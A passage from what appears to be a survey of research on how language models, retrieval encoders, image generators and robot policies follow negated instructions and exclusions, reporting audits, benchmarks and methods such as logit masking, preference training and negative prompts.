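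An automatic judge could not extend the coding to the other responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini matched the human labels 81% of the time, but it never used the categories for abstaining. It therefore counted hesitation as a verdict for or against, which is the same error that forcing an answer produces.

### Commercial models, reasoning and domains

The small open models in the 23-model audit had an average index of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for both the US and the Chinese groups. Some commercial models were also unstable.

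| Model | Index, 16-model audit | Index, 23-model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 without reasoning | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.1 with reasoning | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Gemini 3 Flash looked perfectly stable in the 23-model audit, but its revised score is 0.18, or 0.07 after correcting for chance. All the commercial models in the table came out in 2025, so these scores may not apply to their successors.

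The US models' overall figures look nearly consistent partly because errors in different dilemmas cancel out. In the robbery dilemma, they agreed with "should" 40% of the time and with "should not" 2%. Yet they always agreed that the man should not save his daughter if he had to rob the store. Models that ignored "not" or rejected every negated sentence would not give those answers. In the medical dilemmas, commercial models erred in the opposite direction, agreeing with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93%.

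*Syntactic Framing Fragility* attributes the gap between open and commercial models to "alignment investment", the effort developers put into training models to behave well. It doesn't measure that investment, and the open models it tested had at most 7 billion parameters, so the comparison mixes openness with size. The results for Qwen3 8B, an open model that Elkins and Chun grouped with the Chinese commercial ones, also make the explanation uncertain. It scored 0.34 in the 16-model audit, but a compressed version had domain scores averaging 0.78 in the 23-model audit's charts, close to the small models' scores. Elkins and Chun now say that their data cannot support general claims about open models.

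Written reasoning improved Grok 4.1's overall index from 0.47 to 0.20 in the 16-model audit, but in the 23-model audit its score on the war dilemmas worsened from 0 to 0.57. Moonshot's Kimi K2 improved only from 0.39 to 0.32 in its "thinking" version, and its score on the legal dilemmas worsened from 0.05 to 0.40. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions may also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for all of these changes.

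Random variation in the answers is not the main cause of the instability. If it were, the instability index should fall when randomness is removed. But when Elkins and Chun turned off random token selection on a subset of models, the average index rose from 0.67 to 0.80. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.875), so it doesn't establish their suggestion that randomness hides instability.

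Domain also seemed to matter. In the 16-model audit, the average index was 0.65 for finance, 0.63 for both war and business, 0.45 for law, and between 0.36 and 0.38 for science, education and medicine. Each domain had only two dilemmas, so a single dilemma can determine the ranking. In the 23-model audit, the dilemma about breaking a patient's confidentiality to report a planned assault scored close to zero, so most of the instability in medicine must have come from the other dilemma, the choice between the prisoner and the uncle. Elkins and Chun treat the differences between domains as exploratory.

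### Advice is not obedience

Press coverage spread the early figures but changed what they described. Quantum Zeitgeist's *LLMs Fail Negation 317%* reported that open models endorse "prohibited actions" in 77% of cases with simple negation and 100% with compound negation. The 317% in the headline matches the relative rise from 24% for plain "should" to 100% for compound negation, since (100 − 24)/24 ≈ 3.17. Those two wordings differ in more than polarity, and the calculation relies on converted answers that human coding later showed to be inflated.

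These audits didn't prohibit the models from doing anything, so they measure whether the models give consistent advice, not whether they obey prohibitions. Elkins and Chun also chose dilemmas on which reasonable people differ. Such dilemmas suit a study of opinions but would be a poor test of compliance, because an operating rule usually makes clear what counts as breaking it.

The index does not measure the quality of a model's advice, so a model that recommended robbery under every wording would score a perfect 0. Inconsistency is still a problem for someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague, because the answer may depend on whether they ask if they should or shouldn't. Elkins and Chun suggest asking a model such questions both ways and sending conflicting answers to a person for review, but they have not tested how well this works.

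## Whether models obey "do not" as reliably as "do"

Models obey some negated instructions as reliably as affirmative ones, but others much less reliably. The clearest evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues, who gave models 100 short requests and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They changed only the wording of the requirement.

### One demand in ten wordings

Thirteen models answered each version three times. Zhan and colleagues left two Gemini models out of the main results because their saved answers averaged about three words whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in how the answers were collected. The other eleven models complied at these rates:

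| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | 36.9% |
| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" | 34.0% |
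| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |
| "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N" | 25.2% |
| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% |

These figures come from two rounds of testing, which are comparable because the affirmative wording scored almost the same in both (49.5% and 49.2%). Seven of the nine negated wordings scored reliably below the affirmative one. The exceptions were "Do not fail to answer…" and "Avoid giving an answer that is not…".

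Both exceptions are double negatives, so a model that ignored both negations would still produce the right length. That makes these wordings a poor test of how well models handle "not". They are also the only negated wordings that contain the phrase "exactly N words". Models may rely on a plain statement of the target and do worse when they have to infer it from what the instruction rules out, though Zhan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

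Part of the loss comes from the number's position in the sentence. Across nine models, the affirmative control that put the number last scored only about 3 points higher than "Avoid using any number of words other than N". That small gap depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.8, which complied 35.7% of the time with the control and 83.0% with the "avoid" wording. Seven of the nine models did worse with "avoid". Without Opus, the control averages 36.8% and the "avoid" wording 27.7%, compared with 51.7% for the original affirmative wording. Dropping an outlier after seeing the results can mislead, but the individual scores suggest that the number's position explains much of the loss in most models and that the "avoid" wording adds to it.

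The strongest models followed a plain prohibition about as reliably as an affirmative instruction. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest scores on the affirmative wording, and switching to "Do not use more or fewer than N words" changed their scores by at most 4.3 points, with GPT-5.5 and Sonnet improving slightly. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 55.0% to 29.7%.

The same three models did much worse when the instruction named the target as an exception. With "Use no word count except N", Opus fell from 80.7% to 24.0%, GPT-5.5 from 63.7% to 32.3% and Sonnet from 56.3% to 41.7%. Opus dropped from first place to fifth among the eleven models. A ranking based on one wording can therefore mislead someone who writes instructions differently.

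The strange phrasing does not fully explain these losses. Five people judged whether six of the wordings required exactly N words. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" did, yet models complied with it 12 points less often than with the affirmative wording. For "Use no word count except N", 90% of judgements matched the intended reading.

Zhan and colleagues capped most answers at 120 tokens and turned off GPT-5.5's written reasoning, so their results mainly describe quick answers. They also tested demands that people would normally state affirmatively. Hardly anyone would write "Use no word count except eight", whereas "Do not use bullet points" is a natural request. The audit shows that rewording a demand as a negation can reduce compliance, but the loss may be smaller for requests that people usually phrase as bans.

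### Keywords, ranges and data formats

Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with three other demands. Models had to use a given keyword exactly once, write between 8 and 12 words, or produce JSON, a structured data format, with only the requested fields and no surrounding text.

| Demand | Models | Affirmative | "Do not" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word count | 11 | 49.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% |
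| Keyword exactly once | 6 | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| 8 to 12 words | 6 | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| JSON with only the requested fields | 6 | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

The keyword test had the largest losses, and models failed by leaving the keyword out. Across seven models, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% under the affirmative wording to 58.9% under "avoid", while the share that repeated it fell from 7.5% to 2.5%. The models may have applied the prohibition too broadly, avoiding the word itself when they only had to avoid using it the wrong number of times. If they had ignored "avoid", they would have kept using the keyword.

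This error varied greatly between models. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% under the affirmative wording to 9.3% under "avoid", but Claude Haiku 4.5's barely changed and Sonnet 4.6's rose from 88.0% to 91.0%.

For the range of 8 to 12 words, the small drop under "do not" could be due to chance, but the drop under "avoid" was statistically reliable. Wording may have mattered less here because a looser target gives a model more room for error.

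The JSON results appear to reverse the pattern because of one model, GPT-4o mini, which improved from 7.0% under the affirmative wording to 55.0% under "avoid". The other five models average 14.3% under the affirmative wording, 13.6% under "do not" and 13.7% under "avoid". Two Claude models scored zero under all three wordings, so negation could not have lowered their scores. The test provides little evidence that negated instructions work better in general.

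Together, the four tests support the claim that models obey "do" better than "do not" for some demands and some wordings, but not as a general rule.

### Forbidden words in a game of Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess without using the words listed on a card. The forbidden words are usually the first to come to mind, so they are hard to avoid. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on 194 cards from the Italian version.

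They first asked the model for a description of up to 30 words without mentioning any ban. They then repeated the request, listing the forbidden words and telling the model not to use them or any word with the same root. A program checked for exact matches and related forms, such as "carved" when the card forbids "carve".

| Model | Exact match, no ban | Exact match, with ban | Related form only, no ban | Related form only, with ban |
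|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% | 2.6% | 12.3% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | 55.2% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on | 45.9% | 1.0% | 17.5% | 0.5% |

The instruction cut Gemma's total violation rate from 64.4% to 7.2%, so even a small model avoided most of the banned words it would otherwise have used. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, the total rate fell from 70.1% to 24.7%, so about one description in four still broke the ban.

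With reasoning on, only 1.5% of gpt-oss-20b's descriptions contained a forbidden word or a related form. Candussio and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps enforce the ban, but they applied a repetition penalty only when reasoning was on. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, and common implementations include tokens from the prompt. Because the prompt lists the forbidden words, the penalty could have suppressed them directly. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the 23-point difference comes from reasoning.

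People make similar mistakes when they speak without preparation. Candussio and colleagues collected 39 spontaneous descriptions from human players, and 17.9% contained a forbidden word or a related form, though only 2.6% contained an exact match. When people had time to write their descriptions, the combined rate fell to 2.5%. Each human rate is based on about 40 descriptions, compared with 194 for each model, so the comparison is rough.

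The Taboo study didn't test an affirmative instruction, such as one to include the listed words, so it can't show whether a ban is harder to follow than a requirement. It does show that a ban can greatly reduce, but not eliminate, words a model would otherwise be very likely to use.

### Blocking words during generation

A developer who controls how a model picks its tokens can enforce a ban without relying on the model to obey. The simplest method, called logit masking, works as follows:

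1. Before the model starts writing, a program converts the forbidden words into a list of tokens.
2. Each time the model is about to pick a token, the program replaces the logit of every listed token with minus infinity, which makes its probability 0.
3. The remaining probabilities grow in proportion so that they again add up to 1, and the system picks from the permitted tokens.

Blocking tokens with a total probability of B raises a permitted token's probability from p to p/(1 − B). Suppose a model's next word is "wood" with probability 60%, "timber" with 25% and "metal" with 15%. Blocking "wood" raises "timber" to 0.25/0.4, or 62.5%, and "metal" to 37.5%, so the most likely word is now a near-synonym of the forbidden one.

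Masking guarantees that the listed tokens don't appear, but not that the word doesn't. A model that can't use the token for "Paris" may be able to spell it with the tokens "Par" and "is". Blocking "Par" as well would prevent this, but it would also interfere with words such as "Parliament". A list that contains only "carve" still allows inflections such as "carving". Paraphrases such as "the French capital" share no distinctive token with the forbidden word, so masking can't block them without also blocking much ordinary language.

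To catch inflected forms and words split across tokens, Candussio and colleagues reduced each forbidden word to its stem and blocked every token that began with the stem or formed the beginning of it. This removed an average of 469 tokens per card from a vocabulary of about 262,000. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", an exclamation of surprise, and the program also treated the common Italian words "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden. It blocked 2,171 tokens for that card, including the beginnings of many unrelated words.

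The second method checks each word after the model completes it. If the word's stem matches a forbidden one, the program goes back to the start of the word, blocks its first token at that position and lets the model continue. Ordinary words such as "per" and "la" remain available. Going back requires extra computation.

Both methods eliminated the violations the checker could detect in Gemma's descriptions. With gpt-oss-20b and reasoning on, checking word by word still left a forbidden word in 1.0% of descriptions and a related form in 0.5%, although the method should have prevented both.

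Blocking the banned words also made gpt-oss-20b more likely to give away the answer by using the target word in its description. With reasoning off, it did this in 17.5% of descriptions under either blocking method, compared with 3.1% when it was only told about the ban. With reasoning on, the rate rose from 2.1% with the instruction to 7.7% with broad masking and 12.4% with word-by-word checking. The prompts never told the model not to use the target word, but using it loses the game. When Candussio and colleagues count this as a failure, gpt-oss-20b with reasoning succeeds more often with the instruction (97.4%) than with broad masking (92.3%) or word-by-word checking (87.1%).

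The models also switched to another language in about 6% of the blocked descriptions that human players read. An English translation of a forbidden Italian word would usually pass a check based on Italian stems, but Candussio and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Blocking may nonetheless produce more useful descriptions than an instruction. People guessed the word correctly from 38.1% of descriptions written with blocking (apparently 24 of 63 guesses) and 23.4% of those written under the instruction (apparently 15 of 64). With so few guesses, chance could explain the difference. Candussio and colleagues suggest that models told about a ban become too cautious and write vague descriptions.

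They also tried to suppress forbidden words by changing Gemma's internal activity, without naming the words in the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components, to find the component most strongly associated with each forbidden word. As Gemma wrote, they shifted its activity away from those components. The share of descriptions with a forbidden word or a related form fell from 64.4% to 43.3%, a much smaller reduction than the instruction achieved. The method also caused 44.8% of the descriptions that people read to switch language. Because the intervention was crude, its weak effect doesn't mean that Gemma lacks internal representations of the forbidden words.

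An output filter checks each finished draft and can request another if it finds a forbidden word. If gpt-oss-20b without reasoning broke the ban in 24.7% of independent drafts, three drafts in a row would all fail 1.5% of the time (0.247³). In practice the rate would be higher, because a card that causes one failure is likely to cause another. Like masking, a filter that searches for words can miss paraphrases. A filter that uses a second model to judge meaning can catch some of them, but then the ban depends on that model's judgement.

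### Forbidden topics

Paraphrase is a central problem for topic bans, because a chatbot can discuss a topic without naming it. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots that had to avoid one topic and discuss a related one. In their example, a chatbot for students applying to British universities must not bring up American ones.

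They developed a training method called Direct Principle Feedback, which teaches a model to avoid whatever topic its instructions name. They prepared the training data in five steps:

1. GPT-4 generated about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas, and Castricato and colleagues removed unsuitable ones by hand.
2. An open model called StableBeluga2 wrote conversations in which a chatbot drifted from the permitted topic to the forbidden one.
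3. StableBeluga2 criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to remove the forbidden topic.
4. Filters discarded conversations in which the original reply didn't mention the topic or the rewritten one still did.
5. The original and rewritten replies became a pair, with the rewritten reply marked as better.

This produced 162,000 conversations. Other methods of training with AI feedback often have a model write several replies and rank them. Castricato and colleagues skipped the ranking because they already knew the rewritten reply was better. Rewriting also let them control how the two replies differed.

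They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the better reply. For each pair, the method reduces the loss

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the rewritten reply and y⁻ is the original. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the rewritten reply relative to the original. A larger β discourages the model from moving far from the starting model. Castricato and colleagues chose a fairly large value, 0.5, to preserve the model's other behaviour.

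The test conversations were built from new pairs and designed to bring up the forbidden topic. GPT-4 judged whether each model reply mentioned it.

| Model | Mentioned the topic, no instruction | Mentioned the topic, told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
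| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, instructing either OpenHermes model to avoid a topic did not reduce how often it mentioned that topic. After training, the instruction cut mentions by about half, close to GPT-4's result. Without the instruction, the trained models mentioned the topic as often as before, so they had learned to follow the instruction rather than to avoid the topic in general. Their scores on general benchmarks changed little.

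The remaining failures may be less serious than they look. The judge counted any direct or indirect mention of the topic as a failure, which would include a polite refusal such as "I can't answer questions about American universities". Some test conversations included direct questions about the forbidden topic, so such refusals were likely. GPT-4 also judged its own replies, but its verdicts across four models matched those of two human annotators in 98.5% and 94.5% of cases.

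The experiment doesn't show whether topic bans are harder to follow than affirmative instructions. Each instruction both banned a topic and named a replacement, and Castricato and colleagues didn't test instructions that only named the replacement, such as "Discuss British universities". Their results suggest that much of the failure came from training and that more training could correct it. They left bans on whole categories, or on several topics at once, to future work. The models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

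### Trained habits

Even a model that handles negation well may break a ban because it has a strong habit of doing what is forbidden. A chatbot trained on thousands of bulleted answers may keep using bullet points when told to stop. If habit is the cause, models should also fail at affirmative instructions that conflict with their training.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of conflict with 1,012 requests, half in English and half in Chinese. The researchers listed common features of the answers in chatbot training data, then wrote instructions that demand the opposite. The models that graded the responses agreed with human experts 98% of the time after the researchers adjusted the grading prompts.

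Three of the eight types of request help to separate habit from negation. Some requests ask for code without comments. Others rule out familiar formatting, for example by asking for advice without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. In a third group, models have to give a deliberately wrong answer, which is affirmative in substance but conflicts with their training to be correct. The English scores include:

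| Model | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 83.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 80.1 | 47.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.0 | 71.7 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9 | 44.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 79.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 85.4 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Average of all 22 models | 77.8 | 44.8 | 59.8 |

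All 22 models did better when asked to leave out comments than when asked for unusual formatting, by an average of 33 points. Negation alone can't explain this difference, because both types of request often tell a model to leave something out. Scores on requests for deliberately wrong answers fell between the other two on average. GPT-4.1 failed these requests more than two-thirds of the time, so a model can do badly even when an instruction doesn't forbid anything.

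Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to "cognitive inertia", a tendency to repeat patterns learned in training. This fits the results for wrong answers well, but it doesn't explain why code comments, also a common habit, are so much easier to leave out. Programmers may often ask for code without comments, so models may have seen more examples of that request. Some formatting bans also rule out several things at once, which gives a model more ways to fail. Zhang and colleagues did not train models with and without particular habits, so they can't show that habits cause the failures.

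Written reasoning improved performance on both affirmative and negated requests. In English, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 36 points higher than the non-reasoning version on both unusual formatting and deliberately wrong answers. It scored slightly lower on code without comments, where the non-reasoning version already did well. In Chinese, it scored higher on all three tasks. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model resist a habit, whether or not the instruction contains a negation.

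*Inverse IFEval* provides evidence that models follow some demands less reliably than others, but the difference doesn't match the split between "do" and "do not". The paper doesn't test matched pairs of "do" and "do not" instructions, so it can't rule out an additional effect of negation. The models it tested came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

Experiments on older models show how strongly training can tie behaviour to particular words. Suzuki and colleagues added a harmless ban, "without generating unrelated text", to questions for three models trained on FLAN's instruction templates. They then replaced "text" with nouns common in those templates and "unrelated" with synonyms. A correct answer satisfies all of these bans, so accuracy should have stayed the same.

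When the instruction had no added ban, the largest model, FLAN-UL2, answered 53.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points when the ban contained the word "answers" and by 35.1 points when it contained "questions". Both bans used "without", so the large difference between them suggests that this word wasn't the main obstacle. The model seems to have reacted to the noun as a cue from its training, although Suzuki and colleagues didn't test affirmative phrases with the same nouns.

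## Excluding a category instead of a word

A request for "hotels without a pool" or "shorebirds that are not sandpipers" excludes a category of things rather than a word. A program can enforce a ban on a word by searching for it, but nobody can list every word or phrase that shows that a hotel has a pool or that a bird is a sandpiper. To satisfy the request, a system has to work out what belongs to the excluded category and choose from the remaining hotels or shorebirds.

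### How a search for hotels without pools finds pools

Many search systems use a text encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system encodes the documents in advance, encodes each query when it arrives, and ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the query. For two vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

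Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the problem:

| Text | Hotel | Pool | Garden | Similarity to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "hotels without a pool" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Page of a hotel with a pool | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Page of a hotel with only a garden | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

The query gets a high pool value because it contains "pool", and "without" doesn't lower that value enough. If the encoder had given the query a pool value of −0.6, the hotel with a pool would score 0 and the hotel without one would still score 0.64.

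*ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests search methods on 3,452 queries of this type. ChatGPT wrote each query to be relevant to two related documents, then revised it to reject one of them, and human workers corrected the results. One query asks for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". The search methods ranked the wanted document above the rejected one in 51% to 68% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

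Newer encoders still retrieve documents that the query rejects. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) ran the same queries through two encoders from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. The wanted document appeared in the top five results for about 94% of queries, and the rejected one for 73% to 89%. These rates don't show that the encoders preferred the rejected document, because the two documents are closely related and a system could rank the wanted one first and the rejected one second. But a chatbot that reads all five results would still receive the rejected document.

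Kim and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the encoders. A language model extracts the excluded thing from the query, and the system subtracts each document's similarity to it:

score(d) = s(d, q) − β · s(d, t).

Here, s is similarity, d is a document, q is the full query, t is the excluded thing and β sets the size of the penalty. In the hotel example, if "pool" has the vector (0, 1, 0), the hotel with a pool scores 0.96 − 0.8β and the other stays at 0.64, so the order reverses once β exceeds 0.4. Kim and colleagues also rescale the similarities before subtracting. At β = 0.3, the rejected document reached the top five for 39% to 54% of queries, with almost no loss of wanted documents. At β = 1, it rarely appeared, but the system found the wanted document only about 80% of the time.

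Deleting the exclusion from the query made the rejected document come up much less often, which suggests that the phrase meant to exclude it had made it more likely to come up. But the wanted document also came up less often, so the shortened queries may have matched both documents less well.

The penalty can also demote a correct result that mentions the excluded thing in passing, such as a film's page that lists an excluded actor. A hotel page that advertises "no pool, no noise" could be demoted for the same reason.

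### When the document contains the negation

A search system must also handle negations inside documents. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of passages that differ in a negation. In one pair, the first passage exempts the United States and Canada from a switch to steel coins, and the second includes them. Each passage has its own query, and a system gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct passage first for both queries.

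Random ranking would pass 25% of the time, but no encoder that produces one vector per text exceeded 12%. These encoders gave the two passages nearly identical vectors and tended to rank the same one first for both queries, which always fails. They therefore scored below chance because they were insensitive to the negation, not because they systematically reversed it.

*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer encoders. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%, and GritLM-7B scored highest, at 39.0%. Training on NevIR improved scores on NevIR, but for three of the four types of system it didn't improve scores on ExcluIR, and training on ExcluIR didn't help with NevIR. Training on negation in passages apparently doesn't teach most systems to follow a negation in a query.

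Documents that negate facts can also displace useful ones in search results. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) adds rewritten documents of this kind to six collections. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the share of relevant subtopics covered by the top 20 results fell by 7 to 25 percentage points. Some of this loss might occur with any near-copies, negated or not.

### Excluding a whole category

ExcluIR's queries usually reject one named thing. *QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) combines Wikipedia categories into 3,357 queries, some of which exclude an entire category. One query asks for Indian sport films that are not about cricket. The system must find the answers among 325,505 documents without seeing the category labels. Malaviya and colleagues found that wrong results often came from ignoring the negated part of a query.

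Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* that even the best systems' top 100 results contained at most 42% of the correct answers on average. This measure, called recall, doesn't penalize forbidden results, so a system could score well on "shorebirds that are not sandpipers" while returning every sandpiper.

Queries that combine two requirements can be hard even when neither is negated. Degenhart and colleagues report ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1. LogiCol, an encoder trained for such queries, scored 0.39 on single categories, 0.17 on "A but not B" and 0.12 on "both A and B".

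LogiCol's scores may also overstate its ability. *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking* (2025) points out that *QUEST*'s training and test queries overlap. For example, the training set contains "Books about monarchs but not about France", the test set contains "Books about monarchs that don't include Napoleon", and the answers to the two queries overlap by 75%. A system could learn which books to return for queries about monarchs without learning to exclude anything. When Degenhart and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia pages with invented people and lists of their likes, LogiCol's recall fell to 2%. BM25, an older method that matches words and ignores logical structure, reached 84%.

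SPLADE, an encoder that assigns weights to words, scored 0.10 on *QUEST*'s "A but not B" queries. Subtracting the excluded category's weights from the query helped here too, raising the score to 0.19, but the same kind of vector arithmetic did badly on queries that required two or three categories at once.

### Questions about images

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, tested whether models that read both images and text can answer negated questions. They took multiple-choice questions from existing datasets and had GPT-4o insert a negation, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" They kept the original right answer and one wrong answer, then swapped which counted as correct. This produced 7,379 two-choice questions.

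All 20 models did worse on the negated questions, by an average of 29.7 percentage points. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, dropped from 92.2% to 72.7%. The researchers answered 100 negated questions themselves and got 89% right. Most of their errors were due to a lack of specialist knowledge.

If Qwen2-VL had ignored every "not", it would have scored 7.8% on the negated questions. Its score of 72.7% implies that it applied the negation about 77% of the time, assuming it either applied or ignored the negation on each question. Some model families also showed the U-shaped trend that Wei, Tay and Le had described, with accuracy recovering in the largest models.

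These models predate 2026. Yoon and colleagues tested newer models, partly on images, and found that they also often repeated their original answer when a question contained a negation.

### Drawing something without a cat

Image generators often draw what a prompt excludes. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (*Do not think about pink elephant!*, 2024) gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "draw love without white bear", which pair an abstract idea with an unrelated object. The excluded object appeared in 75.54% of cases. The researchers didn't run the prompts without the exclusion, but pictures of love, despair or wisdom would rarely contain a bear, cat or shoe by chance.

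Naming a replacement for the object reduced the failure rate to 51.78%, and adding a definition of the abstract word reduced it to 65.07%. Both remedies kept the excluded object in the prompt, so neither tested the simplest alternative of leaving it out.

Users of Stable Diffusion can also put the excluded thing in a separate field called the negative prompt. The generator starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step. Normally, it predicts the noise ε in the current image x twice, once with the user's prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference:

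ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w[ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)].

The guidance strength w is usually greater than 1. With a negative prompt n, the program uses n in place of the empty prompt:

ε̂ = ε(x, n) + w[ε(x, c) − ε(x, n)] = wε(x, c) − (w − 1)ε(x, n).

At w = 7.5, the program multiplies the prediction for the wanted image by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction for the unwanted one. At w = 1, the negative prompt has no effect.

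The user enters "cat" rather than "no cats", so the text encoder doesn't have to interpret a negation. But like the search penalty, this method encodes the excluded thing to steer away from it.

### Robots that reach for the wrong object

π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, followed affirmative commands well but almost always failed on negated ones. Li and colleagues tested it on NegaBench, a set of ten simulated scenarios with instructions that exclude an object, an attribute such as red, a relative property such as "nearest", a destination, or a combination of these. Additional training called NegaAlign raised π0.5's success on negated instructions from 2.60% to 88.45%.

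NegaAlign leaves the original model unchanged and trains small layers inserted into the part that processes images and language. These layers have 11.6 million parameters, compared with 3.7 billion in the whole model. They work as follows:

1. Each inserted layer condenses the instruction into a code for its content and a code for its polarity.
2. From the content code, it predicts the content of an affirmative instruction that would satisfy the exclusion.
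3. From the polarity code, it computes a gate g between 0 and 1, which training pushes towards 1 for negated instructions and 0 for affirmative ones.
4. It changes the model's internal vector h for each word to h + gΔh, where Δh moves the vector towards the predicted affirmative content.

Training also makes the internal representation of the image under the negated instruction resemble the one the original model produces under the affirmative instruction. Without this step, success on negated instructions was only 21.35%. When Li and colleagues replaced the inserted layers with ungated ones, success on negated instructions stayed high at 86.65%, but success on affirmative instructions fell to 40.52%.

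| Method for π0.5 | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative training only | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| Affirmative training, with a second model rewriting instructions | 71.6% | 55.7% |
| NegaAlign | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Training on demonstrations of negated instructions | 91.4% | 88.6% |

NegaAlign needs no demonstrations of negated instructions, but it performed nearly as well as training on them. It worked less well on two other robot models, which reached 57.75% and 63.30%.

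Li and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a physical robot arm in five household tasks, with 50 trials of each negated instruction. Each negated instruction excluded one of two tasks the robot had learned, such as handling a spoon or a knife. Success on these instructions rose from 12.4% to 88.8%, while success on affirmative instructions stayed near 91%. A robot that picked one of the two tasks at random and performed it as reliably as usual would succeed about 46% of the time. The original 12.4% is so far below this that the robot probably tended to do the task it was told not to do.

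These gains don't show that the robots learned negation in general. The aim was to adapt them to a known set of instructions, 13 in simulation and five on the real arm. Most of the 13 had only one listed affirmative alternative, so the inserted layers could have learned to replace each negated instruction with a particular affirmative one.

### Choosing by elimination

NegVQA's questions are the simplest elimination tasks, since rejecting one of two options leaves only the other. A model that knows which of two people wrote a book can answer who didn't write it by picking the other person. The older prompts from Jang and colleagues that ask for an incorrect ending work similarly.

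"None of the above" is more demanding because it is correct only if every other option is wrong. If a model correctly rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, independently, it will reject all three only about 73% of the time (0.9³). A low score on such questions could therefore come from occasional errors in judging the options, even if the model understands "none" perfectly.

### Text encoders and language models

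All these tasks require a system to choose from what remains after an exclusion, but the failures arise in different parts of the system. In search, much of the failure comes from the text encoder, which must compress the query before the system compares it with any document. Language models that read the query and the documents together do much better. In van den Elsen and colleagues' rerun of NevIR, OpenAI's o3-mini ranked both passages correctly in 77.3% of pairs, compared with 22.6% for the company's larger encoder.

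Degenhart and colleagues found a similar contrast on *QUEST*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B a short list containing all the correct documents, about ten on average, and only ten wrong ones, which made the task easier. The model's ranking quality for the top five was 0.89 out of 1.

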